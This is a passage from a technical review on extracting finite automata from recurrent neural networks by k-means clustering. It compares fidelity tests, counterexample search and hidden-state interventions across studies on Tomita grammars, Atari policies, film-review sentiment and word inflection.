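| 200 | 99.999994% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that such graphs could help with long sequences that the network handles badly. But the graphs became worse descriptions of the network. When a graph's accuracy, a, exceeds the network's accuracy, b, its fidelity can be at most 1 − (a − b), which falls as the graph improves and the network deteriorates.

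### How much agreement on sampled strings proves

Suppose the graph and the network disagree on a share p of all strings from some distribution. The probability that N random strings contain no disagreement is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If N strings show no disagreement, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. Merrill and Tsilivis tested their graphs on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, so even a perfect score allows a disagreement rate of up to 0.3%. A single disagreement raises the limit to about 4.7/N.

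The bound holds only for strings drawn the same way as the sample. For example, a network that has learned grammar 4 perfectly and a graph that rejects everything have a 99.4% chance of agreeing on all of 100,000 random strings of 200 symbols. The bound would then correctly put their disagreement rate on such strings below 0.003%, even though they disagree on seven out of eight strings of three symbols.

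Reporting fidelity separately for each string length would expose this. Weiss and colleagues did so for networks trained on random ten-state automata. They compared each extracted automaton with its network on 1,000 random strings of each length, and average agreement was at least 99.8% at 10, 50, 100 and 1,000 symbols.

There are only 65,535 binary strings of up to 15 symbols, so a graph can be compared with its network on all of them instead of a sample. By a standard result in automata theory, two automata with m and n states that accept different languages must disagree on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. If a four-state graph agrees with the network on all 65,535 strings, it therefore agrees on strings of every length, provided that the network behaves like an automaton with at most 13 states. Testing short strings can't establish that condition, because a network could follow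 grammar 4 on every string of up to 15 symbols and still fail on longer ones.

### Evidence from the recorded moves

All the tests so far compare answers, so they can't show whether the graph has the right states. The recorded moves give some evidence about this. If $n_{ij}(a)$ is again the number of moves from cluster i to cluster j on symbol a, the share of moves that follow the graph's arrows is

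$$S = \frac{\sum_{i,a} \max_j n_{ij}(a)}{\sum_{i,a,j} n_{ij}(a)}$$

In the six-cluster example for grammar 4, the share is 1,192 of 1,200 moves, or 99.3%. A low share means that many clusters mix hidden states with different successors.

A high share of moves that follow the graph's arrows can be meaningless. With k = 1, every move follows the only possible arrow, and giving each hidden state its own cluster also produces 100%. The analyst should therefore report k and the share of hidden states whose output matches their cluster's label. Listing the arrows with the lowest shares also helps, since the average gives little weight to rarely visited clusters. These counts should come from new strings, because the majority rule picks the arrows that best fit the original ones.

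Repeating the extraction with other samples, random starts and values of k helps rule out a lucky result, but not a systematic error. Merrill and Tsilivis, for example, had five nearly identical failures on grammar 7. Repeating the extraction on separately trained networks compares what the networks learned. If ten networks give the same minimised graph, they have probably learned the same language, but they may still organise their hidden states differently.

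### Searching for disagreements

Searching where the graph and the network are likely to disagree is a harder test than random sampling. Weiss and colleagues compared their own search of this kind with random sampling on networks that recognised balanced brackets, using each method to supply the L* learning algorithm with counterexamples for 400 seconds. For the GRU, random sampling found two counterexamples, the second after a 33-second search, and the resulting automaton agreed with the network on 87% of the training strings. Their own search found ten counterexamples and produced an automaton that agreed on 99.98%.

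One of the ten was a string with unbalanced brackets, which the network accepted even though it had classified all its roughly 44,000 training strings correctly. The network that accepted "25.net" as an email address had classified all 2,000 of its test strings correctly, so its error rate on strings like those is below 0.15% under the bound. The search found this mistake within seconds, while random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one supplied at the start.

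A counterexample, a string that the graph and the network classify differently, proves that the graph is not faithful, because anyone can confirm it by running the string through the network. Finding no counterexample is weaker evidence, since the search may have stopped too early. The search works on any minimal DFA, so an analyst could also use it on a minimised k-means graph.

### Replacing one hidden state with another

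If a graph is faithful, all the hidden states in one cluster should be interchangeable. The most direct test is to let the network read a prefix u, then replace its hidden state with another member of the same cluster or with the centroid. The analyst then feeds in a continuation z and checks whether any output changes.

Suppose a network has read a prefix u, and its hidden state is replaced with another from the same cluster, reached by a prefix v. (For an LSTM, the swap has to include the cell state.) On any continuation z, the altered network gives the same answers as the original network does on v followed by z. The analyst can therefore run this test without access to the network's internals, by comparing its answers on uz and vz. This is the Myhill–Nerode test for equivalent prefixes, applied to pairs from one cluster. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*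 (2025) swaps whole hidden states between sequences to test whether later behaviour follows the state. In a recurrent network, later behaviour must follow the state, so a swap within a cluster tests only the clustering.

For example, the three-cluster graph for grammar 4 puts the prefixes 10 and 100 in the same cluster, along with all others that end in one or two 0s. After one more 0, the network accepts 100 but rejects 1000, so the swap exposes the error. Adding a 1 instead does not expose it, because the network accepts both strings. Random continuations of ten symbols would reveal the difference only about 15% of the time, because most of them lead to the same answer from either prefix. It is better to try every continuation of one symbol, then every continuation of two, and so on.

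Replacing a hidden state with its centroid is a less clean test, because the network may never reach the centroid by itself, and a changed output could result from the artificial state rather than a bad cluster. If the analyst makes this replacement after every symbol, the network can only move among the k centroids, and it becomes exactly the DFA that the centroid rule of Zeng and colleagues produces. The fidelity of such a graph therefore measures how often constant replacement leaves the answer unchanged. On long strings it often changed the answer, since their networks drifted into errors while the extracted DFAs kept to the grammar.

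A partial replacement could show more. The analyst could add $\mu_j - \mu_i$ to a hidden state in cluster i, which moves it to cluster j but keeps its position relative to the centroid. If the network then behaves as it does from ordinary members of cluster j, its behavior depends on the cluster and not on the state's position within it. This would be a good test for networks like the one Cleeremans and colleagues trained, where small differences within groups tracked string length.

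### Forcing the memory through a discrete code

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) came close to replacing the hidden state with a centroid at every step. They studied policy networks, which choose actions in a game or a control task. They first trained an autoencoder on recorded hidden states to compress each state into a short code and then reconstruct the state from that code. Each unit of the code could only be −1, 0 or 1. They then inserted the autoencoder into the policy network, so that at every step the network received the reconstruction instead of its own hidden state. All hidden states with the same code have the same reconstruction, which therefore serves as their centroid.

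They tried this on GRUs with ten hidden units, trained on the seven Tomita grammars, using codes of 8 and 16 units for each. In 12 of the 14 cases, the altered network was as accurate as the original with no further training. The test sets had only 100 strings, so a network with a perfect score could still have an error rate of up to 3%. Minimisation usually gave the textbook automaton, but the two machines for grammar 6 had 11 and 12 states instead of 3. With the 8-unit code, the machine for grammar 5 had 115 states instead of 4.

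The Atari games gave a more mixed result. The ranges below cover four combinations of code sizes:

| Game | Original score | Right after insertion | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 |

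Only the scores measured right after insertion, before further training, are evidence about the original network. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the codes lost information that the network needed. The memory code may not be the only cause, because Koul and colleagues also inserted a second autoencoder for the screen images. Further training recovered much of the score, but it changed the network to suit the codes. The training targets were the original network's action probabilities, which should limit the change.

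Even after that training, rare situations caused failures. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, but the altered network didn't press it and ran out of time. The autoencoder had reconstructed those hidden states badly, and k-means can also represent rare states poorly.

### The same score from opposite machines

Game scores are weaker evidence than fidelity, because two policies can take different actions and earn the same score. Koul and colleagues' smallest machine for Pong has three states, and its next action depends only on the current screen. They concluded that the policy didn't need memory.

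Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, examined such machines before minimisation. They simplified a Pong machine with several hundred states until the next step depended on the screen at only one node. From that node the machine entered one of three loops, depending on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. When they kept only one of the branches, the machine still scored a perfect 21, although it now repeated a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen.

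Two Pong machines both play perfectly, though one uses only the screen and the other only memory. The game was deterministic, so the same actions always produced the same screens, and either the screen or the position in the sequence was enough to choose the next action. The scores therefore can't show which of the two the network relied on.

Danesh and colleagues could remove every such branch in all seven Atari games they studied without lowering the score. In LunarLander, a landing task with random variation, 184 of 195 branching nodes remained in one machine and 230 of 249 in the other. Removing a branch changes the machine but not the network. It shows that good play doesn't require the branch, but the original network may still use it.

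They also found that minimisation merges states that look different to a person, such as frames from separate phases of a Pong round. These merges are correct as far as the actions are concerned, but equivalent clusters can have different roles, so the graph from before minimisation is also worth keeping for understanding how the network is organised.

### Disturbing the hidden state

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, intervened on hidden states. They trained Elman networks with 20 hidden units on the Tomita grammars, two other regular languages, and addition in bases 2 and 4. They added noise to the units during training, which pushed the active units' values close to −1 or 1. The hidden states then formed compact clusters without k-means.

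The hidden states of the network for grammar 3 formed eight clusters. When the network started from different points in one cluster and received the same symbol, the resulting hidden states all fell in a single cluster, which is the second condition for a consistent partition. Minimisation reduced the eight clusters to the five states of the textbook automaton.

They then added random noise to a hidden state and continued with ordinary input, starting from every cluster and using every string of five symbols and noise levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The spread around the expected cluster centres fell almost to zero within a few steps. In the tests they show, the networks also stayed 100% accurate on strings of a million symbols, although the training strings had at most 100. A standard LSTM began to fail on grammar 3 after about 300,000 symbols.

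For these networks, the result answers Kolen's objection that small differences may grow until they change the output. It doesn't carry over to networks in general, because the noise was added in training to produce this stability. The disturbances were also small compared with the distance of about 2 between an active unit's two values, so they don't show what happens to hidden states halfway between clusters.

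The 14 clusters for base 4 addition contain more detail than the network remembers from one step to the next. The weights showed that only one unit fed back into the hidden layer. Oliva and Lago-Fernández think this unit stores the carry, which is all the network has to remember. The other differences between clusters affect only the current output.

### Recent interventions

Other researchers have since intervened on recurrent networks, though not on k-means clusters. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate chains of two to five states, which move between states at random and emit symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. The networks reproduced the chains' output statistics, but their hidden states lingered in a few slow regions that corresponded to output classes, and longer chains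 didn't produce more regions. A graph with one node per state of the chain would therefore match the output statistics but not the regions. They also identified a small set of "kick neurons" that start the moves between regions, and confirmed their role by intervening on them. This tests the mechanism behind an arrow in the graph, which comparing answers cannot do.

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) changes part of the hidden state and measures the effect on behaviour. The policy typically needed about 250 steps to settle into successful behaviour. Starting it with a hidden state saved from a successful run cut this to about 50 steps. When the researchers randomised only the directions they believed mattered, the policy again needed about 250 steps. The same method would suit clusters, where the part to change would be the direction between two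 centroids.

Clusters that look meaningful can fail tests of faithfulness. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied clusters of features extracted from a model's activations, not recurrent hidden states. It reports only one cluster for which predictions from the features and the effects of intervening on them supported the same conclusion.

### Which tests the k-means studies ran

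Most evidence for k-means graphs is about answers:

| Study | Tests of the k-means graph | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | accuracy on strings of 3 to 15 symbols and on longer strings; repeated extraction with ten starting vectors and 13 values of k | a direct count of agreement with the network, searched counterexamples, interventions |
| Merrill and Tsilivis | accuracy on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols; repeated extraction with five samples | searched counterexamples, interventions |

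Merrill and Tsilivis report their graphs' accuracies under the heading "Extraction Faithfulness". Their networks made no mistakes on held-out strings, so these accuracies also measure fidelity, but they don't show whether the graphs' states match the networks'. The paper notes that k-means extraction has no theoretical guarantee of faithfulness. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang and colleagues counted how often graphs and networks agreed, and found a graph for grammar 7 with only 40% fidelity.

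Muškardin and colleagues examined the networks' hidden states using weighted ambiguity, which requires a known automaton and can mislead if the network has learned something else. The swap test avoids both problems because it uses only the network's outputs. Wang and colleagues, and Merrill and Tsilivis, had already stored the hidden states and their clusters, so they could have run the test by feeding their networks more strings.

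## Does it work where no correct automaton is known?

Wang and colleagues, and Merrill and Tsilivis, knew the correct automaton before they extracted one. Nobody knows the correct automaton for a film review or a page of a school reader. An analyst working with real text therefore can't compute weighted ambiguity or compare the graph with the correct automaton, but can still count how often the graph agrees with the network.

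The table below lists four studies that used k-means on networks trained on real text. Earlier sections described how Schellhammer and colleagues drew their arrows and how Ginn and colleagues chose k. In *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, Hou and Zhou (2018) extracted graphs from networks that classify film reviews. In *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, Guoliang Dong and colleagues worked on the same task but put probabilities on the arrows.

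| Study | Task | Network | k | How they set k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schellhammer and colleagues | predict the next word category | Elman, 9 hidden units | 6 to 22 | reported ten values |
| Hou and Zhou | label film reviews | four types, 3 layers of 10 units | 2 | best accuracy among values from 2 to 20 |
| Dong and colleagues | label film reviews | LSTM and GRU, 512 units | 2 upward | raised k until fidelity met a target or time ran out |
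| Ginn and colleagues | inflect, pronounce or modernise words | Elman, 16 to 128 units | 50 upward | best score on held-out words |

Only the two film-review studies measured fidelity. The other two report accuracy alone.

### Predicting the next word category

Schellhammer and colleagues used 106 short sentences from a 1950s primary-school reader. They replaced each word with its category, such as noun or verb, and trained networks to predict the next category. The preceding categories often don't determine the next one, so even a perfect model would make mistakes, and a low score doesn't prove that the extraction failed. They therefore compared their results with n-gram models, which predict each category from the n − 1 categories before it.

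| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Automaton, k = 6 | 43% |
| 2-gram | 48% |
| Network with 2 hidden units | 51% |
| Automaton, k = 8 | 54% |
| Automaton, k = 18 | 60% |
| 3-gram | 62% |
| Network with 9 hidden units | 69% |
| 4-gram | 72% |
| 5-gram | 76% |

All these scores are for the text that the models were built from, which favours models that can memorise more of it.

For the two-unit network, Schellhammer and colleagues plotted the hidden states and looked for groups by eye. The points grouped by the current category, and the groups for common categories split further by the one or two categories before it. They used k-means only for the nine-unit network. Its 18-state automaton had 62 arrows, whereas the 3-gram model had 42 rules and was slightly more accurate. They acknowledge that the 3-gram model is more compact, but argue that the automaton is easier to understand.

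The eight-state automaton gives some support for this. Three of its states follow a noun, but the nouns come at different places in the sentence, on average at the 3rd, 6th and 6th to 7th words. A 3-gram model can't represent position directly. However, the researchers calculated these averages after clustering and didn't test whether the network treats the three clusters differently when the same words follow.

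The automata were also easy to simplify. When Schellhammer and colleagues removed the rare arrows from the ten-state automaton, the number of arrows fell from 45 to 23, but the score fell only from 53% to 51%.

The paper's diagram of the eight-state automaton makes the automaton look more accurate than it is. The diagram gives a percentage of correct predictions for each state. Weighted by the number of visits, these percentages average 69%, which is the network's score, while the automaton scored 54%. The percentages therefore probably describe the network's predictions in each cluster, not the automaton's.

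Nobody counted how often an automaton and the network made the same prediction. Their scores were 60% and 69%, so both must have been right at least 29% of the time, and exactly one must have been right at least 9% of the time. They could therefore have agreed on anywhere from 29% to 91% of predictions.

### What a graph with two states can express

Hou and Zhou trained their networks on 2,000 IMDB film reviews. They compared simple recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and minimal gated units (MGUs), which have a single gate, and trained five networks of each type. They built the graphs from 200 other reviews. Smaller values of k gave more accurate graphs, so they report only k = 2.

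The preference for two clusters may reflect a shortage of data, so it doesn't show that the networks had two states. Each cluster needs its own arrow for every word, and the reviews contain thousands of different words. With only 200 reviews, a larger k would leave most arrows with one recorded move or none.

In the graphs from the MGUs, one state means "positive" and the other "negative", so the current state classifies the review as read so far. Hou and Zhou listed the words that switch the state. In two of the five networks, the words that switch it to positive include "wonderful", "spectacular" and "excellent", and that list has more than 100 positive words and 17 negative ones. In two other networks, the words that switch it to negative include "dullest" and "horrible", and only six words on that list are positive.

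The lists show that the networks respond to sentiment, but producing them hardly requires a graph. An analyst could record the network's label after each word and note which words change it. The graph implies something much stronger, that the current label and the next word are enough to determine the next label.

In a two-state graph, each word has one of four effects: it leaves the verdict unchanged, makes it positive, makes it negative, or reverses it. If no word reverses the verdict, the final verdict depends only on the last word that makes it positive or negative. For example, if "wonderful" makes the verdict positive and only neutral words follow, the graph accepts the review however many times "horrible" came earlier. The graph also can't represent negation properly. If the verdict is negative, "wonderful" makes it positive whether the previous word was "boring" or "not".

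The graphs built with ordinary k-means++ often disagreed with their networks:

| Network | Network accuracy | Graph accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 64.7% | 60.4% | 72.9% |
| MGU | 81.8% | 70.1% | 74.9% |
| GRU | 81.1% | 66.2% | 72.1% |
| LSTM | 72.0% | 66.9% | 75.1% |

(The graph accuracies and fidelities are averages over five networks.)

So the graphs gave a different answer from the network on about a quarter of the reviews. They would probably differ more often on new reviews, because Hou and Zhou tested the graphs on the same 200 reviews they had built them from. They did this so that every word would have an arrow. But if a word occurs only once, its arrow just records what the network did that one time. A new review could also contain words that have no arrow in the graph.

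### Is the graph more trustworthy than the network?

Hou and Zhou claim that the graph is "more trustable than the RNN from which it learned". They suggest that it could replace the network where lives are at stake. They reason that people can follow the graph by hand and that it behaves consistently with the network.

The first part is true, but one definition of interpretability that Hou and Zhou adopt is how consistently a person can predict a model's result. A person can predict the graph's result every time, but someone who used the graph to predict the network's result would be wrong on about one review in four. As a replacement, the graph is less accurate than the network in every row of the table. Hou and Zhou acknowledge that the graphs usually do worse, because dropping the less frequent moves loses information.

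Letting five graphs vote gave better results. Five MGU graphs, built with a variant of k-means that accounts for word position, together reached 85.0% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for the network. On 200 reviews, this is a difference of about six. A fairer comparison would have let the five networks vote too.

The variant is also hard to interpret. It adds one extra number per review to each hidden-state vector. For the j-th word of a review, that review's number is j and all the others are 0. Two hidden states of ten units with values between −1 and 1 can be at most 6.3 apart, but the extra numbers alone put the 50th words of two reviews 71 apart. Unless the extra numbers are scaled down, k-means will group words mainly by their review and their position in it.

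One of the same paper's artificial tasks does have a known correct automaton. The task is to reject strings that contain 000, which is Tomita grammar 4 again. Its smallest automaton has four states, and Merrill and Tsilivis recovered it with k = 20. Hou and Zhou raised k from 2 to 200 and recorded the first value at which the graph reached only 70% accuracy. A graph that rejected every string would score about 57%, assuming random digits and lengths spread evenly from 5 to 20.

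| Network | Gates | Average k at which accuracy first reached 70% |
|---|---|---|
| MGU | 1 | 13.6 |
| LSTM | 3 | 31.8 |
| Simple | 0 | 72.2 |
| GRU | 2 | at least 159.4 |

For three of the five GRUs, no graph reached 70% at any k. The networks hadn't learned the language perfectly, so the extraction may not be the only cause. Still, if the procedure needs dozens of clusters to get mediocre results on a four-state language, a two-cluster graph of film reviews deserves little trust. Hou and Zhou conclude that a network needs gates, but the fewer the better. The LSTM, with three gates, did much better on this task than the GRU, with two, which doesn't support such a simple rule.

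### Following the network's own clusters

A deterministic graph allows only one destination for each word from a given state, which is a poor fit for a network whose response depends on much more of the text. Dong and colleagues therefore kept the less frequent moves and gave each a probability. They also labeled the arrows with cluster numbers instead of words.

The method runs each text through the network and replaces every hidden state with the number of its cluster. A ten-word review might become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, followed by the review's label in the training data. The method then arranges these sequences in a prefix tree, counts how often each branch occurs, and merges two nodes if they end in the same cluster and have similar probabilities for everything that may follow. The result is an automaton in which each state gives the chance of ending in "positive" or "negative".

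They used two sets of texts: 10,662 short sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and 4,663 IMDB reviews of at most 50 words. Starting at k = 2, they raised k by one at a time, aiming for a fidelity of 99% within 400 seconds. None of the automata for real text got there:

| Texts | Network | Network accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | LSTM | 77.5% | 93.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | GRU | 77.3% | 92.0% |
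| IMDB | LSTM | 84.4% | 95.3% |
| IMDB | GRU | 84.2% | 85.5% |

The L* method of Weiss and colleagues ran out of time on both sets of texts. It has to try every symbol after every prefix, and the Rotten Tomatoes sentences contain 20,995 different words.

In a separate comparison, Dong and colleagues applied Hou and Zhou's method to the same networks. Its fidelity was 64% on Rotten Tomatoes and 62% on IMDB, compared with 89% and 96% for the probabilistic automata. Unlike in Hou and Zhou's experiment, these graphs were built from the training texts and tested on texts that had not been used to build them.

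The comparison is uneven, though. Hou and Zhou's graph reads the words and has to track the state itself, so one wrong arrow can make all the later states wrong. The probabilistic automaton reads the sequence of clusters that the network went through, and the last cluster contains the final hidden state, from which the network computes its label. A table with no arrows, listing only the most common label for each final cluster, might do almost as well.

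At k = 2, the automaton has five states: a start state, one for each cluster, and one for each label. Its prediction therefore depends only on the final cluster. High fidelity shows that the final cluster and the path to it carry a lot of information about the network's answer, but it doesn't show that the automaton could predict the path. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their automaton predicts from the network's trace rather than from the text, since they want it to help interpret the network, not replace it.

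They also used the automaton to detect adversarial texts, which someone has altered slightly to make the network give the wrong label. For each text x, they computed

$$T(x) = \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x, \bar{y})}$$

where y is the network's label, and the two probabilities are the automaton's chances of ending in that label and in the other one. An automaton that gives the network's label a probability of 0.85 has T = 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Attackers usually change a text only enough to push it over the boundary between labels, so Dong and colleagues expected adversarial texts to have a lower T.

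The test used 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial texts from each set. The detection score below is the chance that a random adversarial text has a lower T than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The figures are for the GRUs.

| k | States, Rotten Tomatoes | Detection score | States, IMDB | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.68 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.78 | 46 | 0.88 |
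| 6 | 18 | 0.82 | 46 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.84 | 567 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 48 | 0.85 | 1,505 | 0.92 |

Detection works well with eight or ten clusters, but with that many the IMDB automata are far too large to read. The number of states depends on both the number of clusters and how readily the algorithm merges nodes.

Dong and colleagues also omit an obvious baseline, the network's own probability for its label. If adversarial texts lie just over the boundary, that probability should be close to 50%, and an analyst could use it to detect them without clusters or an automaton. Dong and colleagues do note that the detection scores had no clear relation to fidelity, so good detection is little evidence that the automaton is faithful.

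### When only the answers matter

Ginn and colleagues wanted good transducers rather than an explanation of the network, so they were free to change the network to make extraction easier.

Ginn and colleagues first line up the letters of each input word with those of its output, then train an Elman network to predict the output for each input symbol. During training, they penalize the spectral norm of the weights, which is the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. Since tanh never increases a difference, a small norm for the recurrent weights limits how fast small differences between hidden states can grow. The penalty doesn't force the norm below 1, which would make the network forget. The researchers say that the penalty made extraction more robust, but none of their published ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, tests it.

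After k-means, the method looks for inconsistent clusters, meaning those whose states move to different clusters on the same symbol. It drops the rare moves, and if more than one common move remains, it trains a classifier to split the cluster. Splitting a cluster can create new conflicts in the clusters that lead to it, so the method checks those again.

They compared the results with transducers that linguistics students had written by hand, at a cost of about forty hours each. They also ran OSTIA, an algorithm from 1993 that learns transducers without a neural network. It builds a prefix tree from the examples and merges states whenever no training example rules it out. These are some of the accuracies for inflection, such as turning "run" into "runs", on words that were not in the training data:

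| Language | Extracted from network | Written by hand | OSTIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chewa | 99.3% | 100% | 61.8% |
| Tajik | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0% |
| Cebuano | 86.5% | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| Zulu | 69.2% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Swahili | 52.6% | 100% | 56.9% |
| Ingrian | 43.8% | 92.9% | 0.9% |
| Tagalog | 38.3% | 77.8% | 1.9% |

Across the 22 languages with results, the extracted transducers beat OSTIA in all but Swahili. They matched the hand-written ones in Tajik and Cebuano and never beat them. (The Tajik test set has only 16 words, so 93.8% means 15 correct.)

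Pronunciation was much harder. The extracted transducers beat OSTIA in all 15 languages, but their accuracy ranged from 5.7% for Korean to 59.8% for Romanian. Ginn and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the reading direction. The letter c sounds different in "cat" and "cent", but the network must output the sound before reading the next letter. No choice of k can fix this, because the hidden state contains no information about that letter. A different alignment could help by delaying the output until the sound is clear.

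Results on historical spelling were mixed. On Slovenian, the extracted transducer scored 80.1%, compared with 75.4% for leaving every word unchanged. OSTIA did better than the extracted transducers on German, Portuguese and Icelandic.

Ginn and colleagues conclude that their results support the theory that recurrent networks organise their hidden states much like finite automata. This conclusion seems too strong. They trained the networks with a penalty meant to produce such behaviour, and they didn't report how often the transducers agreed with the networks. For inflection, the set of possible inputs is also finite, so a large enough transducer can always reproduce the network's outputs. The Cebuano transducer has 280 states for a training set of 420 words, which is large enough to allow a lot of memorising.

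### State-space models and language models

State-space models are the newer models most similar to recurrent networks. They also carry a fixed-size vector from step to step, so the clustering procedure should apply to them with little change. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) shows how to build a state-space model that reproduces any given finite automaton. Each automaton state gets its own direction in the vector space, and each input symbol gets a matrix that maps every state's direction to that of the next state. The paper addresses what such models can represent, but doesn't cluster the states of a trained model.

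Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are a worse fit. They use all the earlier symbols at each step instead of passing along a single vector, so the vector at one position doesn't by itself determine what happens next. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) and *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) both use L* instead of k-means.

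Some recent studies apply k-means to language models, but they produce a different kind of graph. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) splits a model's written reasoning into steps, clusters a numerical summary of each step, and estimates the probability of moving between clusters. The arrows carry no input symbols, so nobody can run the graph on a new problem and compare its answer with the model's. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) trains a separate network to summarise the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, as it solves mathematics problems. It sorts the summaries into 64 clusters and merges these into 12 groups, which another language model names.

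*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) objects that such graphs change with the layer, how the text is cut into steps, the clustering algorithm and the stage of training. It proposes treating two histories as the same state only if the model's possible continuations after each are indistinguishable. This is essentially the Myhill–Nerode definition, with the probabilities of future text in place of "accept" and "reject".
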